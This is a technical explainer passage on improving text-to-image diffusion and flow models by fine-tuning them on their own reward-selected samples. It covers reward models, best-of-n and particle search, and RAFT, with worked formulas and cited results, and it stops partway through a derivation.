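# Fine-tuning image generators on their own reward-selected samples

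## Background: image generators, reward models and training on selected samples

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Its developers train it on a very large collection of captioned images. The trained model imitates those images well but does not always follow the prompt. It may draw three dogs where the prompt asks for four, or garble the lettering on a sign. Developers often try to correct such errors by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples.

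The examples can come from the generator itself. A developer generates several images, called candidates, for each prompt and scores them with a second program, called the reward model or scorer. The developer then trains the generator further on the high-scoring candidates and repeats the process with the improved generator. Researchers have published versions of this method under the names RAFT, reward-weighted training, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and expert iteration.

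### From noise to image

The generators in question are diffusion models, which Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed to be capable of high-quality images. Their training recipe begins by destroying pictures. It mixes Gaussian noise into a training image $x_0$ over 1,000 small steps, until almost nothing of the image remains. Because the noise is Gaussian, one can jump to any step $t$ directly:

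$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a grid of random numbers the size of the image. A number $\alpha_t$ slightly below 1 fixes how much of the picture survives step $t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these numbers up to step $t$, so it shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image, the step number and, in a text-to-image model, the prompt $c$. It outputs a guess at the noise. The denoising loss is the squared error of that guess, averaged over images, steps and noise:

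$$L_{\text{noise}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,c,t,\epsilon}\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\right\|^2$$

Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise $x_T$ and repeats one update until a clean image is left:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

The bracket removes a little of the estimated noise, and the last term adds a smaller amount of fresh noise $z$ (except at the final step). Two runs on the same prompt therefore differ because they start from different noise and receive different fresh noise along the way. Everything that follows depends on this variation, since a scorer can only pick a better image if the candidates differ.

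Many newer generators use a variant, flow matching. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, connect image and noise by a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, with $t$ running from 0 (image) to 1 (noise). Their network predicts the direction of travel along that line, which is $\epsilon - x_0$ everywhere on it:

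$$L_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,c,t,\epsilon}\left\|v_\theta(z_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - x_0)\right\|^2$$

Esser and colleagues show that the flow loss is equivalent to a noise-prediction loss with a different weight on each noise level, and that these weights don't change the best possible predictor, though they can change how training reaches it. A flow model generates an image by following an ordinary differential equation from noise to image. In its plain form, this process adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise alone determines the image.

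Terminology and notation vary. *ConceptAttention* (2025) notes that Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, another widely used generator, are both flow models of this straight-line kind, but calls them diffusion models for convenience, as most people do. Some papers also reverse the direction of time. In *Solving Inverse Problems with Flow-based Models via Model Predictive Control* (2026), time 0 is noise and time 1 is the image, so the sign of the target flips.

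Neither loss includes a term for whether people like the picture. In 2020, Ho and colleagues compared the full statistical bound that the theory prescribes with their simplified loss on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. Training on the full bound fit the data slightly better (3.70 against 3.75 bits per dimension, where lower is better) but produced much worse images, with an FID, a standard distance between generated and real images, of 13.51 against 3.17. A better fit to the data does not guarantee better pictures, which is one reason to use a scorer.

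The loss also has no term for how an image was made, and needs only a finished image and a prompt. A developer can therefore replace the photographs in the training set with images that the model generated and a search selected, without changing the training code. The drawback is that the network receives information about the search, such as which noise it tried and which attempts it dropped, only through the final images.

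### Guidance and low-rank adapters

Hardly anyone samples from these models with the raw prediction. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train a single network both with and without its condition, by blanking the condition at random for part of the training. At generation time they combine the two predictions and overshoot:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)$$

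With $w=0$ this is the ordinary prediction, and larger values push the image further towards the condition. Ho and Salimans worked with class labels. For text, the blank condition $\varnothing$ can be an empty caption, as in *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), which writes the strength as a guidance scale $s = 1+w$. Stronger guidance makes individual images better but the set of images less varied, so a scorer has a narrower range to choose from.

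The second piece of equipment concerns the training step. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adapters for language models, and image-model developers took them over. The original weight matrix $W_0$ stays frozen, and training changes only a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries, while a rank-8 correction to it has 16,000 parameters. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues report 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning. $B$ usually starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the original model (*BaLoRA*, 2026). After training, one can merge the correction into the weights without adding computation to generation. Leaving the correction out gives back the reference model, the model before any reward-based fine-tuning, which is useful as an anchor.

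### Reward models

A scorer takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a number. The simplest common one is the CLIP score. CLIP is a network pretrained on 400 million image–caption pairs from the web that maps images and text to vectors in the same space. *CLIPScore* (2021) proposed using it to measure how well an image matches a text. The score is 2.5 times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with negative values set to zero, as restated in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025).

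Aesthetic predictors rate how attractive an image is without considering the prompt. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) used the LAION predictor, a linear model on top of CLIP's image vectors, trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. They note that the highest-rated images are mostly artwork. A generator trained on the images this predictor scores highest could well drift towards paintings, even when the prompt asks for a photograph.

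Other scorers learn from comparisons between images:

- ImageReward. For *ImageReward* (2023), annotators rated images on faithfulness to the prompt, visual fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them. The rankings covered 8,878 prompts and yielded 136,892 compared pairs.
- PickScore. Its makers built a web application, Pick-a-Pic, in which users choose the better of two generated images, and trained a CLIP-based scorer on the choices. The description here follows *An Evaluation Framework for Product Images Background Inpainting based on Human Feedback* (2024), which puts the collection at more than half a million images.
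- HPS, the Human Preference Score, which comes from a classifier trained on a separate large set of human choices among generated images.

The last family of reward models uses a vision-language model, which takes images as input and produces text. Black and colleagues prompted LLaVA, an open model of this kind, to describe what was happening in each image, and used the similarity between its answer and the original prompt as the reward. Any other question could be used, such as how many dogs there are. This method can check details that a single overall similarity score obscures, but only those the model can recognize.

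Only testing can show how far to trust these scores. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a scorer on good-or-bad labels for images of objects with given counts, colours and backgrounds. It predicted the labellers' judgements more accurately than the CLIP score did on the narrow kind of prompt they built it for.

### The loop

One pass of the method, a round, has four steps.

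1. Generate: draw several candidates for each prompt from the current model.
2. Score: run the reward model on every candidate.
3. Select or weight: keep the best candidates, or keep them all and give the better ones more influence on the training.
4. Fine-tune: train the model on the result with the denoising loss.

The next round starts from the fine-tuned model. In RAFT, for example, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) keep only the top-scoring candidate per prompt and repeat until the reward levels off. The procedure uses only the scorer's output, so the scorer can be a neural network, a commercial service with inaccessible internals, or a few lines of code. Black and colleagues based a reward on images' file size after compression.

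Results from Lee and colleagues, who ran the steps once on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in early 2023, suggest how often there is a good image to select. Their labellers marked 34.4% of the images for counting prompts as good. If every such prompt had that chance of success, a set of eight candidates would include at least one good image about 97% of the time. Prompts differ in difficulty, so the true share must be lower, and the scorer still has to pick out the good image. Even so, the model could often already draw the right picture, though not reliably, and fine-tuning on selected images tries to make it do so most of the time.

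The name expert iteration comes from work on board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) trained a network to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. The expert was a tree search that played well but slowly, simulating 10,000 games before each move. The apprentice was a network that learned to imitate the expert's choices and picked its moves without lookahead. The improved apprentice then guided the next search towards promising moves, which made the expert stronger, and the cycle repeated.

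Imitation can work very well in that setting. In one test by Anthony and colleagues, the network trained on about 400,000 positions and then won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. Search with the network's help beat plain search in 97% of games, whereas doubling the number of simulations won only 56%. But they also cite an earlier Atari project in which the network fell well short of its expert despite 800,000 examples, so the network does not always match its expert closely.

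With images, the slow expert is a search over candidates, and the apprentice is the generator producing a single image. The search may be best-of-n, which generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest reward, or particle search, which copies promising images and drops the others while they are still partly noise. Unlike the rules of Hex, which settle who has won, a reward model only estimates what people want, so a strong enough search for high scores will also find images that score well because of the model's errors.

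The weighted version of the third step has a precedent in robotics. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) wanted simulated robot arms to improve through practice without sudden jumps in behaviour. Building on a 1997 framework by Dayan and Hinton, they treated the problem as ordinary curve fitting. The arm tries actions, each reward is converted into a positive weight, and the controller is fitted to the arm's own actions, with higher-weighted actions counting for more. Reward-weighted training of an image generator follows the same procedure, with a prompt in place of the arm's situation and an image in place of its action. The analogy is imperfect because a diffusion model's denoising loss only approximates the likelihood used in the original derivation.

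### Search gain and retained fraction

Anthony and colleagues observe that two things control how fast expert iteration learns: how far the expert is ahead of the apprentice, and how close the new apprentice comes to the expert it copied. Both have direct counterparts for images. Write $R_{\text{single}}$ for the average reward of single samples from the current model, $R_{\text{search}}$ for the average reward of the searched images on the same prompts, and $R_{\text{tuned}}$ for the average reward of single samples after fine-tuning. Then

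$$\text{search gain} = R_{\text{search}} - R_{\text{single}}, \qquad \text{retained fraction} = \frac{R_{\text{tuned}} - R_{\text{single}}}{R_{\text{search}} - R_{\text{single}}}$$

Suppose single samples average 0.50 and best-of-8 averages 0.70, a search gain of 0.20. If the fine-tuned model's single samples average 0.62, the rise is 0.12 and the retained fraction is 60%. The user now gets an average of 0.62 from one generation per image, instead of 0.70 from eight.

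Since the fraction is a ratio of two differences, it does not depend on the scorer's zero point or unit, which helps when comparing a study that reports CLIP scores with one that reports ImageReward. When the search gain is small, as it may be in late rounds, random error in the averages can dominate the ratio. The fraction may also be higher on prompts from the training set than on new ones. It can exceed 100%, which would mean that the tuned model's single samples score better than the images it trained on.

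The first question is how large the retained fraction is in practice and what it depends on. The second is when further rounds stop helping. In the example, a second round with the same search gain and retained fraction would raise the average from 0.62 to 0.74. If the search gain halved because the candidates had become more alike, the average would rise only to 0.68. The third question is whether artifacts accumulate. Artifacts are visual flaws or unwanted habits, such as over-saturated colour, that selection carries into the training set. Each round trains on the previous round's output, so a flaw that doesn't affect the score can persist, and one that raises it can grow. The average reward may then keep rising while quality, as judged by people or other scorers, stays the same or even declines, which is known as over-optimisation.

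## Finding high-reward images: best-of-n and particle search

The search gain roughly determines how much a round of fine-tuning can raise the reward. It depends mainly on how much the rewards of a prompt's candidates vary and on how many candidates the developer can generate.

### Best-of-n

Take one prompt, and let $F(r)$ be the probability that a single sample's reward is at most $r$. The best of $n$ independent candidates scores at most $r$ only if all $n$ of them do. Its distribution function is therefore

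$$F_{\text{best}}(r) = F(r)^n$$

Suppose one sample in ten exceeds some reward level, so $F = 0.9$ at that level. The best of eight samples then exceeds it with probability $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%.

The same reasoning gives the density of the selected images. Any of the $n$ candidates can be the winner, and the other $n-1$ must then score lower. If the scorer never produces ties,

$$p_{\text{best}}(x) = n\,F(r(x))^{n-1}\,p(x)$$

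where $p$ is the density of the model's ordinary output. The multiplier depends on where an image ranks among everything the model could draw for the prompt, and it never exceeds $n$. Best-of-8 can make a picture at most eight times as likely as before. A picture that the model could not have drawn unaided stays out of reach.

If the rewards for a prompt are roughly normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected search gain is $\sigma$ times the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. The last column of the table gives the divergence from the base model (see the formula below).

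| $n$ | Expected gain, in units of $\sigma$ | Divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 2.50 |
| 128 | 2.59 | 3.86 |

The first eight candidates gain 1.42 standard deviations, and the next 120 add only 1.17. Dong and colleagues find the same flattening without assuming a normal curve. For rewards between 0 and $B$, they bound the average reward of the best of $K$ candidates:

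$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i\le K} r(x_i)\right] \le \mathbb{E}[r(x)] + B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\log K}$$

The bound indicates the shape of the curve but not its height. From $K=8$ onwards it allows a gain larger than $B$, which is impossible for a reward in that range. Because the curve flattens, Dong and colleagues repeat the whole loop instead of raising $K$ indefinitely.

The relevant $\sigma$ is the spread among images for the same prompt, because the scorer compares only those. Sampling more freely to widen this spread can lower the reward of the best sample. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with a language model, raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 made the responses more diverse but cut the average reward of the best of eight from 3.41 to 2.48. At the higher temperature, they needed 32 responses per prompt to reach 3.43. Lowering an image generator's guidance strength probably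 involves a similar trade-off.

A standard measure of how far selection moves the output away from the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over selected images of $\log(p_{\text{best}}/p)$. Write $U = F(r(x))$ for the rank of a selected image on a scale from 0 to 1. It has density $n u^{n-1}$, so the average of $\log U$ is $-1/n$, and

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log U] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

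The result is the same for every model and every scorer without ties. A coarse scorer, such as a yes-or-no check on the number of dogs, produces many ties, so it moves the output less. The gain grows roughly with the square root of $\log n$ and the divergence grows with $\log n$, so doubling the gain takes about four times the divergence when $n$ is large.

### Particle search

Best-of-n finishes every candidate, including those that already look poor halfway through. Particle search uses the intermediate states to redirect the effort. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, adapted it from methods for simulating rare events and called their version Feynman–Kac steering. It works as follows:

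1. Start $k$ images, the particles, from different noise and denoise them all to a first checkpoint.
2. At the checkpoint, predict the clean image towards which each particle is heading. Rearranging the noising equation gives $\hat{x}_0 = \left(x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. The sampler needs the noise estimate anyway, so this takes no extra pass through the generator.
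3. Score the predicted images and turn each score into a positive weight.
4. Resample: draw $k$ particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Promising particles appear several times in the new set, and weak ones tend to disappear.
5. Continue denoising, with separate fresh noise for each copy so that the copies diverge, and repeat steps 2 to 4 at the next checkpoint.

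One choice of weight is $\exp(\lambda(r_{\text{now}} - r_{\text{before}}))$, where the two rewards come from the current and previous checkpoints and $\lambda$ sets how strongly rewards count. When these weights are multiplied along a particle's path, the intermediate rewards cancel, leaving $\exp(\lambda r(x_0))$. Singhal and colleagues preferred a different weight for their image experiments, based on the highest reward the particle has reached so far, and corrected the final weight to keep the product the same. They used four particles, $\lambda = 10$ and 100 denoising steps, with a checkpoint every 20 steps.

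As the number of particles grows, the finished images approach a definite target distribution, the base density times the exponential of the scaled reward:

$$p_{\text{target}}(x_0 \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)\,\exp\left(\lambda\, r(x_0, c)\right)$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, describe the same target as the distribution that maximises average reward minus $1/\lambda$ times the divergence from the base model. So no distribution with the same average reward has a smaller divergence from the base model.

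Best-of-n samples from a different distribution than the target because its multiplier depends on the reward's rank, while the target's depends on the reward's value. Doubling every reward would therefore change the target but not which candidates win best-of-n. If rewards are normally distributed, the target raises their mean by $\lambda\sigma^2$ and leaves their spread unchanged, whereas best-of-n also narrows the spread. A target with the same average reward as best-of-8 would have a divergence from the base of 1.01, compared with 1.20 for best-of-8, so best-of-8 diverges little more than it needs to for that reward.

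With realistic settings, however, particle search does not come close to sampling from its target distribution. At $\lambda = 10$, a lead of 0.5 in the reward multiplies a particle's weight by about 150, so a single resampling can easily replace all four particles with copies of the highest-scoring one. In their main comparison, Singhal and colleagues also report the highest-scoring of the four finished particles rather than a random one. One can't assume that a training set built this way follows the target distribution, even though in theory the method samples from it.

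### Searching the noise and the tree of partial images

With a sampler that adds no fresh noise, one can search over the starting noise directly. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares three search methods. Random search is the same as best-of-n. Zero-order search tries a few noises at a fixed distance from the current one, moves to the best and repeats. Search over paths takes partly denoised images, adds some noise back to make several versions of each, denoises these again and keeps those with the best predicted images.

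Tree search treats each partly denoised image as a node from which several continuations branch. In Jain and colleagues' version, the algorithm follows promising branches downwards, adds a new continuation, denoises it completely and uses the finished image's reward to update the estimates for all its ancestors. Early decisions therefore depend on the rewards of finished images rather than on predictions of them. The search is slow because each pass builds on the previous ones. *VASR* (Shekhar, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is 4 to 66 times slower than parallel particle methods with the same number of network evaluations.

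In *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, Ramesh and Mardani (2025) search over the noise that the sampler injects at every step. They calculate that the computation needed for a full tree search grows with the square of the number of denoising steps. To use less, they treat each step as a separate problem. They try several noise vectors, some new and some close to the best so far, and keep the one whose predicted clean image scores highest.

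### Gains at equal compute

Singhal and colleagues compared best-of-n with particle search on four Stable Diffusion models, scoring images with ImageReward and using four candidates or particles. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, single samples averaged 0.187, best-of-4 reached 0.737 and particle search reached 0.898. On the larger SDXL, the scores were 0.871, 1.236 and 1.298. Across the four models, best-of-4 achieved 77% to 85% of particle search's gain over single samples.

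*Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (Guimarães and Perona, 2026) repeats the comparison with a fixed budget of four full generations per image. It adds a flow model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and human ratings of how well the images match their prompts. The paper's own method, pruning, starts with eight candidates and keeps the best four after a quarter of the denoising steps and the best two after half, without copying any of them. Each cell below gives the ImageReward score followed by the human rating.

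| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | −0.159 / 0.431 | 0.431 / 0.531 | 1.045 / 0.787 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.655 / 0.594 | 1.098 / 0.682 | 1.336 / 0.831 |
| Feynman–Kac particle search | 0.640 / 0.569 | 1.189 / 0.676 | 1.294 / 0.837 |
| DSearch, a tree search | 0.783 / 0.514 | 1.186 / 0.649 | 1.144 / 0.824 |
| Pruning | 0.827 / 0.624 | 1.224 / 0.713 | 1.380 / 0.841 |

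Here particle search beats best-of-4 on reward only for SDXL, and the human ratings for the two are nearly the same. The set-ups differ in prompts and step counts, and Guimarães and Perona ran best-of-4 with a sampler that adds no fresh noise, which particle search can't use. Each paper's own method also does best in that paper's comparison, so both comparisons call for some caution. Still, at a budget of four, particle search looks like an uncertain and fairly small improvement on best-of-n.

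Particle search is harder with flow models. Copies of a particle come out identical unless the sampler adds noise, but too much noise damages the images of a model trained to follow straight paths. Guimarães and Perona had to tune the noise to the largest amount that did not visibly harm ordinary samples, and particle search still reached a lower reward than best-of-4.

The choice of base model matters more than the choice of search. Best-of-4 raised ImageReward scores by 0.81 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.67 on SDXL and only 0.29 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. If the rewards were normally distributed, these gains would imply standard deviations within each prompt of about 0.79, 0.65 and 0.28. On that estimate, even best-of-32 would gain less on Stable Diffusion 3.5 than best-of-4 does on SDXL. The newer model already scores well on most attempts, and its scores have little room to rise because ImageReward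 ranges from −2 to 2, according to Singhal and colleagues. A developer who starts from a strong generator therefore has a smaller improvement to copy in each round, at least as measured by ImageReward.

Larger search budgets help. Ma and colleagues spent 2,880 network evaluations per prompt on FLUX.1-dev, a strong flow model, enough for 96 candidates at 30 steps per image. On DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, random search raised ImageReward from 0.97 to 1.58. The local methods did slightly worse, with zero-order search reaching 1.50 and search over paths reaching 1.49.

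The evidence for more elaborate searches is mixed. Jain and colleagues report that the optimising variant of their tree search matches best-of-n with up to five times less compute on text-to-image tasks. Ramesh and Mardani report improvements of up to 164% over ordinary sampling. However, Guimarães and Perona tested Ramesh and Mardani's method at a budget of four and found that it fell short of best-of-4 on all three models, with 0.485 against 0.655 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. A small budget may not suit a search that must choose at every step.

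Search also works on models that have already had preference training, which is relevant to later rounds of fine-tuning. Singhal and colleagues tried particle search on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected images. Its single samples scored 0.343 on ImageReward, compared with 0.187 for the base model, but its searched images scored only 0.885, slightly below the 0.898 that the same search achieved on the base model. On GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether an image contains what the prompt requested, the searched images did improve, from 0.546 with the base model to 0.575 with the fine-tuned one.

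### When the searched images become training data

Someone who wants a single picture can judge a search by the best image it finds. A search's weaknesses matter more for a training set, which needs thousands of images that are both good and different from each other.

Particle search is less reliable early in denoising because it scores a prediction of the clean image. That prediction is an average over all the finished images that are still possible, so it is blurry at high noise, while developers train scorers on finished images. Jain and colleagues tested a small diffusion model that generates points in a plane and found that its predictions were accurate near the end of denoising but essentially random at the start. *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Through Iterative Refinement* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds that early errors in the predictions and rewards accumulate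 because a single-pass search never goes back to correct them.

*ProxySearch* (Kim and Lee, 2026) ran a related test on large image generators. It used fast sister models, which other developers had trained to draw an image in one to four steps, to preview what the full model would produce from the same noise. For each of 100 prompts, it ranked 32 noises by the score of the one-step preview and by the score of the full model's image. The correlation between the two rankings (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) was up to 0.80 for simple statistics such as brightness, but at most 0.12 for CLIP, ImageReward and aesthetic scores. Even with four-step previews, the correlation for these scores stayed below 0.16 on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

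In particle search the model predicts its own outcome, so these figures don't apply exactly. Pruning after a quarter of the steps works, which suggests that the predictions are informative by then. A much earlier first checkpoint would risk dropping candidates almost at random.

Another drawback of resampling is what Shekhar and colleagues call lineage collapse, where most or all survivors descend from a single starting noise after a few resamplings. Suppose four particles have equal weights. Any two places in the new set then draw the same parent with probability 1/4. After four such resamplings, two given survivors descend from the same starting noise with probability $1-(3/4)^4$, or 68%, even though no particle ever scored better than another. Unequal weights speed this up. Singhal and colleagues observed that weighting by the highest reward so far, which they prefer, gave better GenEval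 scores than weighting by improvement but can leave less variety.

Survivors tend to look more alike the later their paths separated. Guimarães and Perona point out that the coarse features that matter for matching a prompt are largely settled early in denoising, so copies made at a late checkpoint tend to share a composition and differ only in detail. If a developer trains on all four survivors, that composition can contribute to the denoising loss up to four times. It is safer to keep one image per run and start separate runs when a prompt needs several images. Best-of-n and pruning avoid the problem because each candidate starts from its own noise.

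Shekhar and colleagues attribute much of the collapse to drawing copies independently, as particle methods usually do. A particle with an expected two copies can then get none, or four. Their remedy is an older technique, systematic resampling. It gives each particle a segment of a line, with length proportional to the particle's weight, and places evenly spaced points along the line after one random shift. Each particle gets one copy for every point in its segment. Its number of copies therefore stays within one of the expected number, and if all the weights are equal, every particle survives.

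On a task with handwritten digits, Shekhar and colleagues' sampler scored 0.616 for diversity, against 0.456 for Feynman–Kac steering. On CIFAR-10 photographs the difference was smaller, 0.541 against 0.517. But for text-to-image generation they switched to a variant that redirects every extra copy to the sample that currently scores highest, because they wanted one high-scoring image and the intermediate rewards were noisy. A developer who is building a training set may want the original version for its diversity.

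A set of selected images can lack variety even when each image comes from its own noise. On ImageNet, where the model draws a named class such as a breed of dog, Ma and colleagues selected samples with image classifiers and found that the set became less varied as the search budget grew. A classifier judges one image at a time, so selection repeatedly favours the most typical views. The local searches lost less variety because they stayed close to their random starting points.

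A harder search also selects more strongly for the scorer's mistakes. If a flaw appears in 1% of a model's images and always gets the top score, it will appear in about 8% of best-of-8 winners and 72% of best-of-128 winners. Ordinary scoring noise has a milder effect. If a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normal and equally variable, half of the gain in score from searching is error at every $n$, so the amount of error in the training set grows as the gain does. If large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, error's share of the gain also grows with $n$.

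Ma and colleagues found that selecting images with one scorer can lower their scores on others. With 96 candidates per prompt on FLUX.1-dev, selecting with the aesthetic predictor raised the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 6.38 but lowered the CLIP score from 0.71 to 0.69. Selecting with CLIP raised the CLIP score to 0.82 but lowered the aesthetic score to 5.68. On prompts that test specific textures, selecting from 64 candidates with the aesthetic predictor scored 0.583, below the 0.629 achieved without search, while selecting with ImageReward scored 0.736.

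These side effects were small, and a language model that graded the DrawBench images from 0 to 100 gave higher grades to the searched images under every scorer. Ma and colleagues attribute this to search leaving the model unchanged, so each selected image is still one the model would generate. But in Guimarães and Perona's study, DSearch on Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat best-of-4 on ImageReward and got a clearly lower human rating, so choosing the search method by ImageReward alone would have produced the worse training set.

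Combining scorers offers some protection. Ma and colleagues ranked the candidates by aesthetic score, CLIP score and ImageReward, then selected the one with the best average rank. ImageReward rose to only 1.41, compared with 1.58 when they selected by ImageReward alone, but the language model's grade was higher, at 88.2 compared with 87.1.

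## Training on the top-ranked images: RAFT and threshold filtering

After a search produces scored candidates, the developer must decide which ones to train on. The simplest rules keep some images and discard the rest. RAFT keeps the best candidate for each prompt, while *DreamSync* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2023) keeps only candidates that pass fixed thresholds for faithfulness and attractiveness. The choice of rule matters most for difficult prompts, where even the best candidate may be wrong.

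### RAFT step by step

RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, takes a generator, a reward model, a collection of prompts and two numbers: $b$, the prompts per round, and $K$, the candidates per prompt. Its output is a fine-tuned generator. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw $b$ prompts $c_1,\dots,c_b$ from the collection.
2. Generate $K$ candidates $x_{i,1},\dots,x_{i,K}$ for each prompt $c_i$ with the current model.
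3. Score them all and keep the best one for each prompt, $x_i^* = \arg\max_j r(x_{i,j}, c_i)$.
4. Fine-tune the current model on the $b$ pairs $(x_i^*, c_i)$ and start the next round from the result.

For a diffusion model, step 4 minimises the ordinary denoising loss, averaged over the kept images. The reward determines which images are kept but does not appear in the loss, so all kept images have equal weight. The other $K-1$ candidates do not contribute to the loss.

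Dong and colleagues generate new candidates in every round because they consider a fixed training set too narrow. To match the best possible model, a fixed set would have to cover everything that model might produce. They recommend the largest $K$ that computing power allows, although the gains are modest. In their tests with a language model, increasing $K$ from 8 to 32 candidates raised the final reward from 2.18 to 2.33.

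### Rank instead of reward value

As in any best-of-n selection, only the order of a prompt's candidates matters to RAFT, not the size of their rewards.

This is useful because many scorers have no meaningful zero point. Dong and colleagues trained the reward model for their language experiments on pairs of responses to the same prompt, using the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

$$P(x_1 \text{ beats } x_2 \mid c) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\left[r(x_1,c) - r(x_2,c)\right]\right)}$$

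The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same prompt-dependent quantity to both rewards changes no probability. The comparisons therefore cannot determine that quantity. A score of 1.2 for a portrait and 0.9 for a street scene might mean that the portrait is better, or only that portraits get higher scores. Comparing candidates for the same prompt avoids this problem.

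Ranking may also help when the scores are noisy. In a language-model test, Dong and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the rewards. The noise made PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, learn much more slowly and reach a lower true reward. RAFT with 32 candidates was much less affected. Noise sometimes lets a worse candidate win, but the selected samples are still much better than the model's average. Ranking doesn't protect against consistent errors, though. If a scorer gives over-saturated images higher scores, ranking will select them however the scores are scaled.

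Ranking also discards the size of the rewards. A top-ranked image has the same influence on training whether it beats the other candidates by a small margin or a large one, and the best of eight bad images counts as much as the best of eight good ones.

### Separate generation and training

Step 4 needs only finished images and their prompts, so a developer can generate the candidates, unload the generator, load the scorer, and train later. RAFT therefore needs only one model in memory at a time, while PPO usually needs four: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model, and a critic that predicts future rewards.

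The training images can also come from another model. Dong and colleagues tried this with language models, training the small GPT-Neo-2.7B on responses selected from the larger LLaMA-7B. GPT-Neo's reward rose from −1.23 to 0.739, compared with 0.210 when it trained on its own selected responses.

The developer can also inspect the training set before using it. In an early version of the language experiment, the reward model mistakenly gave higher scores to responses with emoji and the # sign, and the language model soon inserted them at random in its answers. Dong and colleagues noticed that the selected responses had become less diverse, and cleaned or deleted the affected ones. Someone could similarly check selected images for watermarks or odd colours, provided they know what to look for.

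### The optional penalty for drifting away

RAFT can also penalise candidates that the reference model would have been unlikely to produce. It then ranks by an adjusted reward:

$$\tilde r(x,c) = r(x,c) - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}$$

The average of the logarithm over the current model's output is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the current model is 100 times as likely as the reference model to produce a candidate. The penalty is $0.1 \times \log 100$, or 0.46, which lowers a reward of 0.70 to 0.24. The candidate then ranks below one with a reward of 0.40 that both models are equally likely to produce. In the first round the two models are identical, so the penalty is zero for every candidate.

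In the language experiments with 8 candidates, setting the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.1 kept the model closer to its starting point but lowered the final reward from 2.143 to 2.029. Fluency and diversity barely changed, because they had been stable without the penalty. Dong and colleagues therefore leave the penalty as an option for users who need an explicit limit on how far the model moves.

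A language model makes the penalty easy to compute. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, and the network outputs those directly. A diffusion model can arrive at the same image along many noisy paths, and the image's probability is an integral over all of them:

$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\; dx_1\cdots dx_T$$

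Nobody can evaluate this integral exactly for a large image generator. One substitute uses only the path that the sampler actually took. Each step adds Gaussian noise of known variance $\sigma_t^2$ around a mean $\mu$ that the network predicts, so the log ratio for one step is

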